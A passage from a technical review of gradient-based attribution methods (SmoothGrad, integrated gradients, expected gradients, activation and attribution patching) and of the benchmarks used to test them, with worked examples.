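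SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation unless the noise reaches beyond the flat region. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never takes the input below 1, and the average gradient is still 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the samples fall below 1, so the average is 0.16. Neither average matches the 1 that $x$ added to the output.

For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They inspected maps for 200 random images by eye and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients. But a map that matches the outline of an object may look right without reflecting how the network works.

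The noisy maps may also be faithful. Backpropagation computes derivatives accurately, so the fluctuations are in the function itself, but it is unclear whether they matter to the prediction. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) was still developing a theory of why adding noise to the input reduces noise in the map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used SmoothGrad to clean up its maps, while noting that the noise might come from either the model or the attribution method.

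### Adding up the gradient along a line

To explain the difference between two outputs, we can follow the function all the way from one input to the other. Take a baseline $x'$ and move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, so that the point at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the output is the integral of its rate of change along the line. By the chain rule, that rate is a sum with one term for each feature:

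$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Each feature's term is its integrated gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

We multiply the change in each feature by the average derivative of the output with respect to that feature, taken along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The result is the feature's share of the difference in output when all the features move from their baseline values in proportion. The scores add up to that difference by construction, a property called completeness.

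For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the line runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives a credit of 1, whereas the gradient at 2 alone gives 0.

Integrated gradients also corrects gradient × input when features interact. For $f(x,y) = xy$ at (3, 2), gradient × input gives each feature a score of 6. These scores total 12, but the output is 6. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives over the points $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), where $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and the derivative with respect to $y$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5. The scores are therefore 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 1.5 = 3, which sum to the output.

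A computer can approximate the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

In the ReLU example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give about 0.993, if the program sets the slope at the kink to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of backward passes instead of one. The attributions should sum to the change in output (completeness), so a noticeable difference is a sign of too few points.

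In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with plain gradients by blacking out the 5,000 pixels that each method ranked highest in each of 150 images, about 10% of the image. The network's score fell more when integrated gradients chose the pixels. The test somewhat favours integrated gradients, because their baseline was a black image and blacking out a pixel moves it to that baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that the altered images are unnatural, so the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the importance of the pixels.

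Later work by Sundararajan and colleagues has a more persuasive example, from a network that predicts how molecules behave. Integrated gradients gave identical scores to atoms that had different neighbours in the same molecule. This looked wrong, and when they examined the architecture, they found that it wasn't combining information about atoms and bonds properly.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method is best. When an explanation looks wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, the altered inputs may be unnatural, or the method may be at fault, and they found no test that separated these causes. They chose instead to write down properties that a good method should have:

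| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline |
| Linearity | The scores for $af + bg$ are $a$ times the scores for $f$ plus $b$ times the scores for $g$ |
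| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero |
| Symmetry | Two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six wherever the integral exists. Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the ReLU example shows. (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid that failure by changing the backward pass, but break implementation invariance.)

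The method predates deep learning. In economics, it is the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974 for dividing a project's cost among its participants. The function gives the total cost of meeting everyone's demands, and the baseline is zero demand. Each participant pays their demand times its marginal cost, averaged as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their full amounts.

### What the uniqueness results prove

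Other routes from the baseline to the input also give scores that add up correctly. For $xy$ at (3, 2), we could raise $x$ to 3 first and then raise $y$ to 2. The output stays at 0 while $x$ rises, so $x$ gets 0 and $y$ gets 6. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) describes these scores as areas. If we draw the route in the rectangle between (0, 0) and (3, 2), the score of $x$ is the area below the route and the score of $y$ is the area above it. The straight diagonal splits the rectangle in half, so $x$ and $y$ get 3 each.

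Sundararajan and colleagues gave a two-part argument for the straight line. They first claimed that methods of this kind, called path methods, are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry. Mathematicians later found errors in both parts.

The first claim relied on a theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem assumes costs never fall as demands grow and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as its inputs grow, and its attributions can be negative. Without those assumptions, a route on which a feature overshoots and doubles back also satisfies the axioms, although the theorem was meant to exclude it. They repaired the claim by adding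 an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. The axioms then allow only routes that never double back and averages over such routes.

The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom barely constrains features with different values. In the $xy$ example, $x$ is 3 and $y$ is 2, so it allows a curved route. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that takes the straight line whenever symmetry requires it and a curve otherwise. This rule refutes the claim of uniqueness, though they admit that it is artificial and see no reason to use it.

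Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved corrected versions. For example, among routes that never double back, the straight line is the only one that satisfies symmetry and gives the same scores after a change of units. In the earlier temperature example, switching from Celsius to kelvin no longer changes the score, because the baseline shifts along with the temperature.

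These theorems prove that anyone who accepts a particular list of axioms must use integrated gradients, but they can't prove that the axioms capture what people mean by importance. For the function $x^{100}y$ at (2, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives $x$ a share of 100/101 because $x$ appears 100 times in the product. The Shapley value, which averages each feature's effect over every order of switching features from baseline to input, gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but it is a reasonable answer to someone who asks what happens when a feature is missing, because setting either feature to 0 removes the whole output.

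The same disagreement arises for $\min(x, y)$ at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x$ and the Shapley value again gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best. Sarpong and Commey cite a later theorem that no method can satisfy every requirement on a short list of reasonable ones.

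### Choosing a baseline and a path

Integrated gradients explains a difference, so someone has to choose what to compare the input with. For $xy$ at (3, 2), the choice changes everything:

| Baseline | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (6, 4) | −9 | −9 | −18 |

In the second row, $x$ gets zero because it equals its baseline value, so the formula multiplies its average derivative by zero. This is reasonable if we want to know what changed between (3, 0) and (3, 2), but misleading if we want to know whether the model uses $x$, since the output would be 0 without it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even though the network may recognise the bird by its colour. A white baseline would avoid this, but it would give zero to the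 white pixels of a swan.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal. Otherwise, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions relative to that picture could reflect the alteration. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and all-zero embeddings for language models, although no real text has such embeddings. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image.

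Even with a good baseline, the points between it and the input may not be worth studying. By completeness, a part of the line where the output hardly changes contributes almost nothing to the total. For the GoogLeNet images whose output had levelled off at $\alpha = 0.2$, nearly all the credit therefore comes from versions at less than a fifth of their normal brightness. The scores depend heavily on how the network behaves on very dark images, which may be unlike most of its training data.

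The straight line from the baseline to the input can also pass through regions with noisy gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the line with a path that adapts to the model to avoid this noise. The scores still sum to the change in the model's output, but the explanation now depends partly on the rule for choosing the path.

A straight line can also run along a kink. With a baseline of (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) consists entirely of points where $\max(x,y)$ has no gradient. If a program computes the function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + y$ and sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, all the credit goes to $y$, which violates symmetry. If it uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x) + x$ instead, all the credit goes to $x$. The two programs compute the same function but get different scores, which violates implementation invariance. The scores also change abruptly near a tie, from (1, 0) at (1,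 0.99) to (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that small changes to the input of a ReLU network can cause disproportionate changes in its integrated gradients.

### Averaging over baselines

Instead of relying on one baseline, we can average over many. The usual name for this is expected gradients, a method that Erion and colleagues proposed in 2021 using training examples as baselines. In the notation of Lundstrom and colleagues, who studied its axioms, the score is the average of the integrated gradients over a distribution $D$ of baselines:

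$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb E_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big], \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb E_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big]$$

A program can estimate each feature's average attribution across baselines by repeatedly choosing a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input, multiplying the gradient there by the change in each feature, and averaging the results. For $xy$ at (3, 2), with baselines (0, 0) and (3, 0) equally likely, the average attribution is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 for $x$ and (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 for $y$.

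Expected gradients explains why an output differs from the average output over the data, which is often a natural question to ask. A black pixel can now get credit from every baseline in which it isn't black. But a feature that has the same value in the input and in every baseline still gets zero credit, however much the model relies on it. The explanation also depends on the dataset, so the same prediction could be explained differently using another hospital's data.

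### Apollo Research's case and the objections

Researchers also average gradients along paths inside language models, to find the circuits responsible for a behaviour. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by an AI safety organisation, defends the use of integrated gradients to measure how strongly a feature in one layer influences a feature in the next. (Here a feature is a direction in the space of activations.)

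The post's main argument is that activations have no natural coordinates. We can rotate a layer's axes and describe the same vector with different numbers. If the rotation puts the whole vector on one axis, the post argues, that axis should get all the credit because the other coordinates are zero. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), the activation is (1, 1), and the new coordinates are $u$ along the diagonal and $v$ at right angles to it. A path that changes the first original coordinate before the second leaves the diagonal and comes back. For the function $uv$, this path gives $v$ a score of 0.5 and $u$ −0.5, although $v$ is zero at both ends. Along the straight line, $v$ stays at zero and both scores are zero.

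The post concludes that only integrated gradients satisfies this requirement and the four standard axioms. Its proof assumes that only path methods satisfy those four axioms, which Lundstrom and colleagues disproved. The proof needs at least one further axiom, non-decreasing positivity.

The completeness requirement also means that the direction that mattered for a single input is always the direction of the activation itself, as a reply under the post acknowledges. For $xy$ at (3, 2), integrated gradients gives 3 to each original coordinate, but if we rotate the axes so that one points along (3, 2), that coordinate gets all 6. Apollo Research avoids this problem by taking the root mean square of the scores over many inputs. The combined scores no longer satisfy completeness, but the researchers say they have found no case where this caused trouble with a good choice of axes.

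They also say that they have no principled way to choose the baseline. Using zero, the obvious candidate, in every layer is inconsistent if the network contains a sigmoid, a common non-linear function that turns an input of 0 into 0.5. Using averages can also be inconsistent. If the inputs to a ReLU are −1 and 1, their average is 0, for which the ReLU outputs 0, but the average of its outputs is 0.5.

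One commenter sees no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and rejects completeness as a goal. Two small functions show what is at stake:

| Function and input | Effect of setting $x$ to 0 | Effect of setting $y$ to 0 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ at (3, 2) | −6 | −6 | 3 and 3 |
| $\min(1, x+y)$ at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the first function both features are necessary, and in the second either is sufficient. In both cases, scores that add up to the output can't match the effects of removing one feature at a time. A defender in the same discussion replies that scores without some such constraint hardly count as attributions. Completeness is useful for dividing up a total, such as an insurance premium. But someone who plans to switch off one component wants to know what effect that will have, and the table shows that integrated gradients can get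 this wrong.

For testing one connection, switching a feature off is faster than integrated gradients, because it takes a single forward pass while the integral takes many forward and backward passes. Integrated gradients is faster for testing all the connections between two layers, according to replies to another commenter who asked about this. With 1,000 features in each layer, testing how every connection affects the model's loss by switching it off takes a million forward passes, while integrated gradients with 50 points takes 50,000 forward and backward passes. But if we only want to know how the next layer responds, 1,000 forward passes are enough, because switching off one feature shows its effect on all 1,000 features there at once.

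## How have gradient explanations of inputs fared in tests?

Explanations are hard to test because the right answer is seldom known. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew which features mattered to a network, we wouldn't need to estimate their importance. Each test therefore has to replace "importance" with something measurable, and that choice can decide the result. For example, the earlier function $\min(1, x+y)$ has a gradient of zero for both features at (1, 1). These scores are right by a test that removes one feature at a time, because the output stays at 1, but wrong by a test that removes both together, because the output falls to 0.

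### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two checks based on the idea that an explanation of a network should change when the network does. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

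Plain gradients passed both checks because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a neural network.

The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients were mixed. With random weights in several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the bird in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was similar to the original. But when pixels were ranked by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. For the same reason, a white digit on a black background stands out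 whatever the weights are.

These checks can detect a method that ignores the model, but passing them is weak evidence that a method such as gradients measures importance. A program that scrambled the weights into arbitrary scores would also pass.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that failing a sanity check may not prove much either. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, the correct map for a trained network highlights it, and the correct map for a random network might too. They therefore designed tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, while the maps for a random network covered both photographs.

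The evidence for this objection is mainly example maps, which readers must judge by eye. These maps do show that guided backpropagation depends on the model at least sometimes, so its failure in the original checks was partly due to the choice of images. The objection does not change the result for plain gradients, which passed both versions of the checks.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing the highest-scoring pixels, as Sundararajan and colleagues did, produces images unlike any the network has seen. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that got 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet images right. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the image's average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar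 to the network, rather than from the loss of information.

Their remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) allows for this. It computes the scores for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels, and trains five new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better a method is at finding informative pixels, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be.

Plain gradients did worse than a random ranking of the pixels on all three datasets (everyday objects, food and birds), whether the test removed 10% of the pixels or 90%. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also did worse than random, and none of these three methods beat an edge detector. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, but squaring each noisy gradient before averaging gave results far better than random.

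Part of the failure seems to come from the signs of the derivatives. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores without averaging, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so its main effect is probably to move large negative derivatives from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Saliency maps normally use absolute values, so "slightly better than random" is the fairer summary of their performance.

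A more basic problem is that retraining produces a different network. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the gradient of the model $x_1$ correctly identifies the only feature the model uses. But if we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model can use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. They remove several fractions of the pixels so that a sharp drop appears once all the copies are gone.

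A map's shape also affects its score on the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which proposes a competing method, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed using integrated gradients. It also improved its own method's result just by smoothing the maps.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, studied this effect directly. They removed pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, neither of which used any information from a model:

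| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A rectangle can cover a whole bird, while covering scattered pixels leaves enough visible for a network to recognise it. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods and baselines before using them to choose pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the differences were small.

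This weakens the case against plain gradients, whose maps tend to be scattered. It also casts doubt on the success of the squared and averaged gradients, which Hooker and colleagues noticed were removing whole objects. We cannot tell from the test how much of that success came from finding what the network used.

### The largest gradients against the smallest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the two ends of the ranking. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, then trained one network on images containing only the top fraction $k$ and another on images containing only the bottom fraction $k$. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

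$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking should give about 0. A negative result means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classifying the images than those with the largest.

For ordinary networks, the results depended on the dataset and architecture. A small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers had positive scores at every fraction of pixels kept below 100%. A similar network trained on pictures of clothing did about as well as a random ranking at most fractions. ResNets, which are deeper networks with skip connections, had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when the images kept less than 40% of their pixels.

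Shah and colleagues also tested robust networks, which they trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. These did much better on all four datasets. On the house numbers, with 10% of the pixels, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the ordinary network. Allowing larger alterations during training raised the scores further.

The choice of metric doesn't explain the failures. Shah and colleagues used gradients of the logits but found similar results for the gradient of the loss, which doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount. The shape of the maps could still affect the results, since pixels with large gradients may be more or less scattered than those with small ones. Like ROAR, the test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels rather than what the original network used.

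### A dataset with a known answer

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, which is direct evidence that they relied on the digit.

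The gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary gradients were picking up places where a digit could have been. When they tested this by always putting the digit at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and not the pattern. They call the earlier highlighting of both blocks feature leakage.

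A simple model shows how it happens. Suppose an input has ten numbers, of which one of the first five is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The sign of that number determines the class. The model

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every input correctly. If $x_3 = 1$, it is the only evidence for the class, but the gradient is 1 for all five of the first features. Shah and colleagues proved that a solution with equal gradients of this kind exists for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. They also trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on these inputs and saw the same pattern.

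The gradient correctly indicates that raising $x_1$ would raise the output, but it doesn't show where the evidence was in this input. Gradient × input would work here, giving 1 to $x_3$ and 0 to the others. It might not work on BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant pattern contains non-zero pixels.

Robust training therefore helps people who can choose how to train their network. It offers little to someone who has to explain an existing network, because the robust network is a different model and may make its predictions differently.

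### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed in their explanations of the same prediction. They mostly judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. Almost all thought it made no sense to compare the scores themselves across methods.

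The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. The methods often disagreed, for both simple and complex models. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

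Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since one may measure sensitivity and the other contribution. For the linear model $3a - 2b + 1$ at (1, 4), the gradient is 3 for $a$ and −2 for $b$, while gradient × input gives 3 and −8. Ranked by magnitude, $a$ comes first under the gradient and $b$ under gradient × input. Feature agreement for the top feature is therefore 0, although both sets of scores are correct. The survey shows that many users lack a principled way to choose between methods, but it doesn't show which method they should have chosen.

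Deliberate manipulation is a further problem, because people can alter some explanations while leaving the model's predictions unchanged.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define importance by what the scores let a user predict. Suppose we want to know whether a model's output rises or falls as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value $x_j$, with the other features fixed. Their theorem says that scores from certain methods can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. It has four conditions:

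1. The method is complete for every model, input and baseline distribution, with the average output over the baselines taking the place of the output at a single baseline.
2. The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. The feature can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond $x_j \pm \delta$, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to values in that interval but outside $x_j \pm \delta$.
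4. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours we want to tell apart, it includes every function that behaves that way within $\delta$ and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere.

Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the scores to choose between the two behaviours satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule is right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same measure for models with the second behaviour. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can improve on it in the worst case.

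Two models with one input show why. Take $x = 2$, a baseline of 0 and $\delta = 0.5$. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises as $3x$ until $x = 1$, then falls as $4 - x$. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so any complete method must give $x$ a score of 2 in both. But within $\delta$ of the input, raising $x$ increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy the first two conditions. The plain gradient doesn't, because it isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example, the gradients are 1 and −1, which correctly distinguish the two models.

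The gradient is not necessarily reliable over a fixed distance. Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for a small enough $\delta$, it can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not. But they choose one $\delta$ for the whole class of models, and the claim then fails if the class contains all ReLU networks. A constant function and a function that is flat at the input but starts to rise steeply halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood both have a gradient of 0 at the input, although only the second is sensitive to the feature. The claim is correct if $\delta$ can be different for each model.

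The theorem also concerns the worst case over a very large class of models, and a trained network may be easier to explain than the worst one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured the output. They then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change and whether they identified features with unusually large effects.

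Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on the tables, but every method was close to random on the images. This is disappointing for gradients, because the changes were fairly small and affected one feature at a time. However, the image features were single pixels, which usually have little effect, so the image test is a poor guide to whether a map finds the right region.

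They recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. This is reliable but can take a lot of computation. In their example, detecting whether a model responds to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, even with a limit on how fast the output can change.

Other impossibility theorems have different conditions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail for very simple functions that contain a group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about ranking correlated features when several models fit the data.

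### Language models in 2026

Tests on language models usually remove words or keep only some of them, then measure how the model's predictions change. One such test uses each word's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping the word. It replaces the embeddings of the dropped words with zeros and compares the next-word probabilities with the original ones. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do well on this test merely by giving high scores, because these keep more of the text whether or not they identify the right words.

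On film reviews, random scores preserved the prediction better (0.132) than gradient × input (0.086) or integrated gradients (0.089). But they also kept 80 words on average, about four times as many as the other two methods (19 and 18).

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Taking their square roots gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, and leaves their order unchanged. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise each method's results as the area under a curve.

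They tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three classification datasets and two sets of open-ended writing tasks. The "keeping" test measures how well the high-scoring words preserve the predictions, and the "removing" test measures how much the predictions change without them. Higher is better in both. All the methods scored lower on one of the models than on the other, so the table gives the lower average first:

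| Method | Keeping | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.365 and 0.427 | 0.499 and 0.779 |
| Plain gradient | 0.467 and 0.500 | 0.490 and 0.878 |
| Gradient × input | 0.467 and 0.504 | 0.493 and 0.878 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 and 0.504 | 0.499 and 0.864 |
| Value zeroing | 0.463 and 0.495 | 0.516 and 0.766 |
| ReAGent | 0.419 and 0.459 | 0.502 and 0.761 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.454 and 0.487 | 0.520 and 0.919 |

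Value zeroing is the closest of these to occlusion, since it sets a token's representation to zero inside the network and measures the effect. ReAGent uses a second language model to suggest replacement words. Huang and Chan developed Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with information from attention, so they were comparing the other methods with their own.

In the keeping test, the three gradient methods clearly beat random scores and did about as well as value zeroing. Gradient × input was the only method in the top three for both models. In the removing test, the three gradient methods beat random scores on only one of the two models. Huang and Chan also found that methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. They aren't sure whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong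 order.

Grad-ELLM's lead in the removing test depends heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The test divides the change in predictions by the change from zeroing the whole text, and on BoolQ this ratio was above 1.5 for every method on one of the models. BoolQ therefore counts for much more than the other datasets in that model's average. Without BoolQ, value zeroing has the highest average for both models.

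Integrated gradients may also have been at a disadvantage because Huang and Chan, to save memory, used only 16 points along the path, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. Retraining, as in ROAR, would add texts with zeroed embeddings to the models' training data, but retraining a large language model for every method and every share of the text would take an enormous amount of computation.

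## How are gradients used on components inside a network?

An input attribution can show which words mattered to a prediction, but not where in the network those words had their effect. To find that out, researchers differentiate the metric with respect to activations instead of inputs. They can check the results directly by overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the network run as usual.

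### Averaging the gradient at a neuron

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, gave an early general definition. They cut the network at one layer, so that $h$ computes the layer's activations from the input and $g$ computes the metric from those activations. The internal influence of neuron $j$ is then

$$\chi_j = \mathbb E_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\Big|_{z=h(x)}\right]$$

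where $z_j$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is a distribution over the inputs we want to explain. If $P$ contains a single image, the influence is the plain gradient at the neuron. If it covers all the images of a class, the influence describes how the neuron affects the metric across that class. The user also chooses the metric, which can be a difference such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible".

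The choice of $P$ matters because derivatives can differ in sign between inputs. Suppose the metric is $z_1 z_2$ and two images produce the activations (1, 3) and (1, −1). The derivative with respect to $z_1$ is 3 for the first image and −1 for the second, so the influence, averaged over both, is 1. If the second image produced (1, −3) instead, the influence would be 0, even though the metric depends on $z_1$ for each image.

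Internal influence is an average sensitivity. It doesn't show how much a neuron's activation contributed to a particular output, because the contribution depends on what the activation would otherwise have been.

### Activation patching

Activation patching gets the missing comparison from a second run of the model, which provides an alternative activation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates this with GPT-2 Small and two prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead, so the right answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

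To patch a component, we run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. We then run it on the corrupted prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved one, and let the later layers compute from it. If the metric rises towards its clean value, the component carries information about which name should come next.

When Nanda patched the residual stream one position at a time, the important position in the early layers was the third name in the sentence, the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the important position became the last word, where the model makes its prediction. The experiment therefore showed where in the network the information moves from one position to the other. It could not show how the model determines that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts and the processing they share cancels out.

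The direction of patching also matters. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run finds components that are sufficient for the answer, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds components that are necessary. Suppose the model outputs "Mary" if either of two heads signals that John is the repeated name. Restoring one head in the corrupted run then recovers the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run doesn't change it. If the model needs both heads, restoring one doesn't recover the answer, and corrupting either one destroys it.

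A partial recovery can also mislead. With these symmetrical prompts, the metric might go from −3 in the corrupted run to 3 in the clean one. An intervention that made the model rate both names equally likely would bring the metric to 0, which looks like 50% recovery even though the output gives no indication of which name is correct.

### Attribution patching

Patching takes one forward pass per component. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once with a gradient. Let $M(a)$ be the metric in the corrupted run when we set one component's activation to $a$ and leave everything before it alone. Patching measures $M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}})$. The first-order Taylor approximation around the corrupted activation is

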